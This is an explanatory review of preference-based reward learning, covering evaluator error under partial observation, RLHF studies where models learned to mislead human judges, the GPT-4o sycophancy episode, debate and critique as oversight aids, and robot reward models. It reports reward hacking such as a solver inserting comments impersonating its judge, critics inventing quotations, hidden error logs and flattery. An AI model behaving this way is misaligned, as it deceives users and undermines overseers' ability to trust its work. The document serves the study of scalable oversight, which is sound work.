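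Judging by prospects could help with long tasks. In chess or football, the score stays the same for long stretches, so almost any two short clips would tie on total reward. Someone who knows what good play looks like can still see which side is doing better, but Knox and colleagues acknowledged that people with less expertise will be worse at this. The need for expertise weakens the optimists' argument that someone judging a game of Go only has to know who won, which is true of a finished game but not of a clip from the middle of one.

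### Why the wrong assumption often works

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that training based on total reward works. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. With regret-based labels, the reward model learns an approximation of each action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The advantage is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every worse one.

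An agent can safely use exact advantages as its reward. No policy can earn more than 0 in total, and a policy earns 0 only if it always chooses one of the best actions, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward. The task also becomes easier to learn, because the agent finds out at once whether an action was good. This may help explain why agents trained on human labels sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward.

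However, errors in a learned approximation can lead an agent to move in loops. If small errors give 0.1 to each of four moves that form a loop, each lap earns 0.4. With no time limit, the agent can then earn more by circling than by finishing the task, like the player who steps back and forth near the ladder. Knox and colleagues found that the mistaken assumption does little harm if this kind of error is controlled. They still recommended the simpler approach of taking the action with the highest learned advantage.

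An advantage also depends on the environment in a way that a reward for reaching a goal does not. If someone opens a shorter route through a maze, reaching the exit is still good, but the old advantages penalise the first step along the new route. This could make a learned reward less useful when the environment changes.

### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also try to change how people answer. The contractors in both Atari projects had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip, which in effect told them to ignore what was likely to happen next. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether such instructions work. People learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game on a grid and then compared pairs of routes. The researchers tried to get some of them to judge by total reward and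 others by regret.

| Method | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each route | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in one game, then testing them in another | Yes | No |
| Changing only the wording of the question | Small | Not statistically significant |

The first method works only if the true reward is already known, so it has little practical use. Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because the training tired them. There was also less room to improve, because the untrained group in that experiment already fitted the regret model better than the trained group fitted the total-reward model.

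The reworded question for total reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Its small effect suggests that the similar instruction in the Atari projects did not entirely stop contractors from considering prospects. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers tried to draw attention to where each path had led by asking which path people would prefer "to start with", but the answers moved significantly towards regret.

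In most of the tests, rewards learned from the steered answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often. In one exception, training people to use total reward in the same game made the learned reward worse. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this happened because total reward doesn't always identify the true reward.

Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, and everyone had learned the true scoring rules beforehand. In a task with no written reward, nobody could teach labellers those rules. The results can help a developer choose how to phrase a question, but they don't show whether people could judge prospects in an environment they don't understand well.

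### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled people until researchers added white lines to show depth. In a larger environment, evaluators may not see everything that matters. They may see a coding agent's final report, for example, but not every file it changed. ReQueST has a similar limit because it depends on people recognising danger in the clips they see.

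Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that evaluators see part of a run, form a belief about the rest, and compare runs by how good they expect them to have been. With enough labels, training then maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks on average:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\big[G(\tau)\big]\Big].$$

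Here $o$ is what the evaluator sees when the agent follows policy $\pi$, $B(\tau \mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator assigns to a complete run $\tau$, and $G(\tau)$ is that run's true total reward.

A policy's average apparent reward equals its average true reward, plus the average amount by which evaluators overestimate some runs, minus the average amount by which they underestimate others. If the policy that looks best has less true reward than the best policy, it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both, because it looks at least as good. Lang and colleagues called the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They called the decrease in underestimation "overjustification", which means giving up true reward to make a better impression.

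An invented example, close to one of theirs, shows both. An agent installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The installation works 80% of the time and is then worth 10, while a failure is worth 0. The log normally stays blank unless there is an error. The agent has three options:

- **Install normally:** The true reward averages 8.
- **Hide error messages:** The log is always blank. This makes later repairs harder and costs 1, so the true reward averages 7.
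- **Print detailed proof of every step:** The evaluator can see exactly what happened, but the clutter costs 2, so the true reward averages 6.

A trusting evaluator assumes a blank log means success and gives it 10. A sceptical one thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean success or failure and gives it 5. Neither knows about the downside of hiding errors.

| Option | True reward | Apparent reward to a trusting evaluator | Apparent reward to a sceptical evaluator |
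|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hide error messages | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Print detailed proof | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Training on the trusting evaluator's judgements produces an agent that hides errors, while training on the sceptical evaluator's judgements produces one that wastes effort on proof. Both evaluators end up with something worse than a normal installation, even though neither clicks the wrong option by accident. The agent does not need to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever looks better.

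More labels from the same evaluators would not help. Lang and colleagues showed that a learning algorithm can sometimes infer the true reward if it has an accurate model of what evaluators can see and how they form beliefs. In other realistic cases, several rewards fit every possible label equally well. Evaluators then need to see more, as the white lines that researchers added allowed them to do.

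### Do language models learn to mislead evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes language models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people believed with what was true.

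They trained the models on three rewards. For the passages, one reward model had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and another from preference labels on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programs, a handwritten rule rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which was meant to imitate people's quick checks. Only the Chatbot Arena reward came from preference labels as defined here.

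Real people then judged the model's answers from before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each passage question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
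|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, so most of the increase in approval was undeserved. In the first row, people's judgements of the trained model's answers were less accurate than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

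Wen and colleagues also found that the models already invented evidence before training, but afterwards the inventions were more believable and the arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. In one example, the program written after training passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier program looked obviously wrong but passed 58.3% of the full set. Models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

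### A review of the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this work but found problems in the code, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them off after 482. According to a check by GPT-4o, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. Because the models usually lacked the text they needed and the reward models could not check the answers, training could teach little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

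The researchers then ran a corrected version of the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. The predicted reward also rose, so the model was improving at the task.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full text. But the original pattern, in which the predicted reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. This conflicts with their statement that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking, because the newer model or the new prompts must have helped to stop it.

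They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but they doubted that this explained most of the result.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues said they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long text. They had not told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and they pointed out that widely used training software also cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper mentioned neither the shortened passages nor the reward models' missing text, and had presented its setup as standard practice.

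The reply is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that can't check the passage, since busy people often approve work without checking its sources. It is a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, because a developer would normally give that model the text it needs. The corrected experiment suggests that when the model has the text, learning to answer correctly can be the easier way to earn reward.

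The review did not challenge the measurements of human error, so they still hold. They show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to real people when the reward is assigned without a way to check the facts, but they are poor evidence that this happens in ordinary preference training. For complex tasks, the missing information may be realistic, since a person judging a large piece of software can't read all of it. Critique and debate are attempts to give that person more information.

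### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising human feedback can produce misleading models, and note that this has happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from that of paid annotators, who work from instructions and usually have no personal stake in the answer. Users rate answers to their own questions and may simply enjoy being agreed with.

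The best-known commercial case of a model becoming too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

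Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and added newer data. OpenAI concluded that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. Users rate one answer at a time with the buttons, so their ratings are not preference labels in the strict sense, although a comparison between two answers could favour flattery in the same way.

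OpenAI released the update because its automated tests looked good and a small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The user trial could not have exposed the problem reliably because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users were pleased. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

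Users could read the full answers they rated, but they could not see at the time how following the advice would turn out.

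## Whether AI assistance extends human judgement

Assisted evaluation is meant to give people information they lack when they judge an agent's work. AI critiques, debate between AIs and breaking work into parts have each shown some benefit in experiments. The purpose is to produce better agents, but few researchers have trained an agent on assisted judgements and measured the result.

### Breaking a task into parts

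People normally have to read a novel to judge a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this by training a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to work in stages. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries at different stages, and a reward model learned from the comparisons.

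Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and every summary is a tenth as long as its source. If the model summarizes 1,000 words at a time, it writes 100 summaries of the novel's passages, then ten summaries of those summaries, then one summary of those ten. A person judging any of these 111 summaries has to read only 1,000 words of source text.

People who had read the books then rated the final summaries, and about 5% of the summaries matched the average quality of human-written ones. This is one of the few tests of assistance that measured the trained agent. However, there was no comparable agent trained without decomposition, because collecting judgements of whole-book summaries would have been too slow.

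The method assumes that people can judge a part without knowing the rest. A dropped glove in chapter two may seem trivial until it identifies the murderer in chapter thirty, and someone comparing summaries of chapter two has no reason to prefer the one that mentions it. Losses also accumulate. If each stage keeps 90% of the important details, only 73% remain after three stages.

### Critiques written by a model

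A critique shows the evaluator where to look without dividing up the work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, which gave the researchers known errors to train and test a critic on. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

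Critics also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes in its review of this work. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones.

False alarms matter more as agents improve. Suppose a critic reports a bug in 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If an agent gets 100 of 1,000 programs wrong, the critic flags 80 faulty programs and 180 sound ones. If a better agent gets 10 wrong, the critic flags 8 faulty programs and 198 sound ones. An evaluator who trusted this critic would mostly mark down sound programs.

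Both experiments measured how well people or critics found flaws. Neither trained an agent on the assisted judgements.

### Debate with human judges

Debate should help most when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

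Often, though, evaluators can read the work but lack the expertise to assess it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in this situation with 507 people across five conditions. They wrote 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic, for example, that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each.

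In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which might be false, and the participant could ask it questions. Carro and colleagues used this condition to imitate ordinary training on human feedback, in which evaluators hear only the agent's own case.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
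| Debate, majority vote of several people | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three increases with debate were statistically significant, but the gain for individuals is less impressive than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so participants who forgot their earlier answers and guessed at random would have gained almost nine points. After the intervention, the debate group was about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but the groups had only 92 and 80 people, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

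More confident judgements were more often correct. Across the individual debates and a similar condition with group discussion, 61.3% of judgements made after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard low-confidence judgements before fitting a reward model, although this would leave the hardest cases with the fewest labels.

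Participants chose between two statements of fact, not two pieces of an agent's behaviour, and no agent trained on their answers.

Training would require far more judgements than people can provide, so most plans for debate use a model as the everyday judge. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with model judges. Without any planted beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so debate may hurt the performance of judges that are too weak to follow the arguments.

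### Training an agent through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went on to train the agent, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to solve competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no further training. It read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the agent's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour. The votes are verdicts on single solutions rather than preference labels, but the agent can exploit the judge's errors just as it can exploit a reward model's.

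In the debate version, the same network also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was $1-r$, so it gained whatever the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy and to train a third agent for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
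| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

With the judge alone, the agent's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the small gain of two percentage points, because developers often can't tell when to stop training.

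Debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the agent's accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

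The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. This supports the idea that more debate can make up for a weaker judge, although the solver's replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

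Two simpler remedies made things worse. Asking the solver to write its work as short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly. Asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to faster reward hacking than asking it about one, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. The second result may not apply to people, since the judge was an AI and the task had definite answers, but it is a direct reason for caution about replacing human preference labels with a model's.

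Maths is a convenient test because a program can check the answers. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in subjective work, where developers would most need debate.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another approach is to train a stronger model on labels from a weaker supervisor, even though some of the labels will be wrong. A large pretrained model may already be able to recognize a good answer, so the labels might be enough to bring out that ability without teaching the model the supervisor's errors.

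Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model trained on weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model trained on correct labels} - \text{small model}}.$$

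If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model would reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 70% with weak labels gives a PGR of one half.

The results depended heavily on the task. On standard language tasks, the largest student trained by the weakest supervisor recovered nearly 80% of the gap when an extra training term encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, which is what a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Training the student on the unlabelled dialogues first added 10 to 20 percentage points.

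The poor result bears on optimists' hope that pretrained models will need less guidance about what people want. A model may have learned the relevant concepts from its training text, but weak labels did little to make it apply them to preferences. The experiment measured how accurately reward models predicted choices and did not train agents on the reward models' output.

The 45% that Kenton and colleagues recovered is a similar ratio, but it isn't directly comparable because they measured from the accuracy of an agent trained without debate, not from the weak judge's accuracy. The result still shows that a weak supervisor can provide a better reward when the stronger model helps it.

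Such help may not be enough if the difference in ability is large. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four games between language models to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger side would win about ten of every eleven ordinary contests, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and below 14% for the other three games. The paper also considered chains of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Its estimates cover only success in games, and it did not train the stronger models on the overseers' verdicts.

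### Can models replace expert judges?

If models judged difficult work as well as experts do, developers could use them to produce labels in bulk. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research, whose quality no program can check. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

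The experts often disagreed. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched those of researchers from the other pair only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, but it reached 68% when a researcher reported strong confidence in a revised judgement. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preferences 77% of the time.

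The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the lowest-scoring model agreed with about 41%. With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by ten points either way, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing and no other model was clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

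Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. When the researchers removed the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. Developers might be able to correct this specific bias, but until they do, an agent trained on such a judge would learn to exploit it.

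In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their answers while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their answers. Another reader pointed out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

A much larger survey also found that models were poor substitutes for experts. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports more than 25,000 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists. A reward model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the human ratings, beat the leading models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists about as well as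 human peer reviewers agree with one another. A fairly small model therefore still learned something from human labels that much larger models lacked. The labels also carry human biases, since the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own.

### When the assistant shares the agent's errors

The most serious objection to AI assistance is that an assistant may have the same blind spots as the agent, since developers often build both from the same model, as Kenton and colleagues did. If a critic misses 20% of an agent's mistakes, adding a second critic with unrelated blind spots would reduce this to 4%. Adding a copy of the first critic would still leave 20%, and the agreement between the two would make the evaluator more confident.

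Supporters of debate reply that even a copy will look for flaws if its reward depends on finding them. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned from its reward to attack them anyway. When they separately trained the critic on the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. A copy of the solver could therefore recognise many of the solver's mistakes. But when they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. In this experiment, the judge seems to have been a bigger obstacle than shared blind spots. On a task with no known answers, nobody could train the critic on correct answers or check whether both copies were making the same mistake.

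Another reply is to use different models as judges. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had panels of these judges discuss each debate before giving a final answer. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which may be due to chance.

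The reason seems to be conformity. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that was right but outnumbered switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was wrong and outnumbered. In varied panels of three, the rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively. The result for varied panels is encouraging, but the false beliefs came from the researchers' instructions. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors that don't come from instructions.

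People could also remain on the panel, since their mistakes may differ from those of models. Carro and colleagues tried this by having each participant discuss the question with two models that argued for opposite answers. Participants' accuracy was 50.5% at the start, 54.3% after reading the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, and neither increase was statistically significant.

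## Preference training of robots, game agents and software agents

In the earlier experiments on games and simulated robots, most agents began with random behaviour, and their reward models began with no knowledge of the world. Developers can now start both from large pretrained models. In the robots and the video game described here, pretraining removed much of the exploration problem and reduced the number of labels needed. It has done less to help people judge long runs of behaviour or to make agents act on what they have learned about people's wishes.

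### What pretraining supplies

Ibarz and colleagues needed an expert's recordings to get an agent started in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining serves the same purpose on a larger scale. A robot policy trained to imitate a large collection of recorded movements can already reach, grasp and lift. Even if it completes a new task only one time in five, the reward model has successes to compare with failures.

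Pretraining also helps the reward model. In 2017, the reward model had to learn to recognize a ball on the screen from a few thousand human choices. A vision-language model has already learned from images and text what balls, drawers and spilled drinks look like, so the labels are needed mainly to connect these concepts to a reward. Leike and colleagues hoped for something like this in 2018.

Pretraining doesn't remove the danger of reward hacking, since Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation in language models that were already pretrained.

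### One reward model for many robots

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on more than a million recorded runs from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people and simulations. Earlier general-purpose reward models learned from successful demonstrations, where they could treat the halfway point as 50% progress. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot that drops a cup near the end hasn't made steady progress. Comparisons avoid this problem because they only require marking the failed run as worse than a successful one.

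A program made all the comparisons, in three ways:

- It paired a successful run with a failed or less complete run of the same task and preferred the better one.
- It paired runs of two different tasks, chose the instruction for one of them, and preferred the run that matched.
- It reversed part of a successful run, so that the robot seemed to undo its work, and preferred the original.

The reward model, Robometer, started from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It learned to predict these preferences and to estimate progress and success from each frame. Every clip had eight frames, so the model couldn't infer a run's quality from its length.

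Liang and colleagues then recorded 976 new runs at three institutions, using six kinds of body, three of which were missing from the training data. They measured how well each reward model ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same task with Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} - \text{pairs ranked wrongly}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Guessing would score 0, and a perfect ranking would score 1. If there are no ties, Robometer's score of 0.64 means it ranked 82% of pairs correctly. The table also shows results for unseen tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

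| Version of the reward model | New real-world runs | Unseen simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs added | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| As above, but without the pretrained model | 0.01 | −0.14 |

Comparisons helped even before the researchers added failed runs. Without the pretrained model, the rankings were no better than chance, but that version also had only 500 million parameters and a different design, so the last row overstates the effect of pretraining. General pretraining was not enough by itself. After training on the same 11,000 runs from another robot dataset, the original vision-language model scored 0.10 and Robometer scored 0.80.

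The best competing model, RoboReward, was trained to rate progress from 1 to 5 and scored 0.50 on the new real-world runs. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so a large part of its advantage came from its larger dataset.

The researchers used Robometer and RoboReward as frozen reward models to train real robots. The robot started with π0, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. On a one-stage task, training with Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, while the robot trained with RoboReward finished at 20%. People only had to put the objects back between attempts.

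Each success rate comes from 20 trials. The difference in the first comparison, 17 successes against 11, could partly be luck, but the difference in the second, 14 against 4, is hard to explain by chance. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake, with no new labels to correct it.

Robometer is encouraging evidence for frozen reward models because it worked on tasks it had not been trained on. But each robot trained for only 10,000 steps, starting from a policy that could already do the task occasionally. This is a much easier test than the Atari test, where new agents learned from scratch for 50 million steps.

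In simulation, the versions of Robometer that ranked runs better also trained policies faster. On two unseen tasks, agents trained with the best version needed a quarter to half as much experience as agents rewarded only for success. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could eventually master with the success reward, so this experiment measures how fast agents learn, not whether Robometer makes harder tasks possible.

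Robometer also can't detect contact forces or a weak grip until something visibly goes wrong, and eight frames may miss an important moment in a long task. A program produced the labels by simple rules, so Robometer's results are good evidence that comparisons work as a training format, but not that people can judge complex behaviour.

### Replacing one preference with several

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examines human judgement. A robot might have to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one run it uses its gripper instead, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may reasonably disagree about which run is better overall, and one person may answer inconsistently.

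Torne and colleagues let people name their own criteria, such as speed, hygiene or care, and compare runs on each one. Their reward model takes a run and a criterion written as text, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each criterion separately.

A pretrained vision-language model helps because people may describe similar criteria in different words, such as "speed" and "efficient". The reward model can treat these as similar, whereas a separate network for each phrase would have to learn its criterion from scratch.

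The policy then learns to reproduce recorded runs, given each run's scores on every criterion. The user gets good behaviour by asking for high scores. The robot's new attempts join the collection, people label them, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested this method on four real tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. Each method had 20 attempts per task, and this one averaged 38 percentage points better than the next best. The alternatives included learning from one overall preference per pair, learning from success-or-failure labels, and plain imitation.

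The simulation results help explain the gain. In one task, a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating all the demonstrations | 4% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful new runs | 9% |
| Learning from success and time remaining | 17% |
| Several criteria, averaged into one score | 18% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 73% |
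| One overall preference, same number of labels | 79% |
| Several criteria, kept separate | 84% |

Preferences helped far more than success labels, because the demonstrations contained few complete successes. But splitting the preference into criteria added little in this task, since the difference between 79% and 84% is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The method of training the policy on the reward mattered much more. The version that averaged the criteria used the same reward model as the best version but trained the policy differently, and it succeeded only 18% of the time.

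Training on separate criteria had a clearer advantage when no demonstration combined the desired qualities. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. The policy trained on separate criteria combined the two and placed the nut on the right-hand peg faster than any demonstration had, while an agent trained on overall preferences did not.

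For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of runs and produced 1,477 labels under 41 names, about five labels per pair. Each label took about half as long as an overall preference, because people watched the videos once and then answered several questions. Five labels still take longer than one overall preference, so the method saves time only if the extra labels are useful.

People's criteria also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first checked whether it had made each fold, and later looked for wrinkles and poor alignment. Online feedback had a practical advantage here, since nobody had to anticipate the finer criteria at the start.

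*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretrained robot policies can follow preferences stated in their instructions. Its benchmark of 312 simulated tasks covers 37 individual preferences, such as placing a mug with its handle facing outwards or keeping away from part of a table. Without extra training, the policies followed stated preferences poorly. They could learn the preferences from demonstrations, but still had difficulty applying them to new tasks, combining them and dealing with conflicts between them. The study used instructions and demonstrations instead of preference labels, but its results are still a reason to doubt that telling a pretrained robot what people want is enough.

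### Treating a correction as a preference

People who supervise a real robot often take over the controls when it is about to make a mistake. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot proposed. These labels require no work beyond the supervision. However, they compare only single actions, and the robot never carries out the rejected one. They also show the robot what to do instead, which ordinary preference labels do not.

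In a state $s$ where a person took over, training adjusts the robot's action $a$ to reduce

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_{\text{human}} \rVert - \lVert a - a_{\text{rejected}} \rVert\big).$$

This moves the action towards the person's choice and away from the rejected one. The weight $\beta(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when the robot's current action appears to be as good as the person's, so the robot can outperform its supervisor. The robot also trains on a reward of 1, which a trained image classifier assigns when the task is complete.

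In the experiments, a Franka robot arm had to press a bell from above, push a ball, or pick up a soft sandbag and put it down. The figures are success rates without human help.

| How the method used interventions | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As preferences, with the task reward (OHP-RL) | 100% | 70% | 68% |
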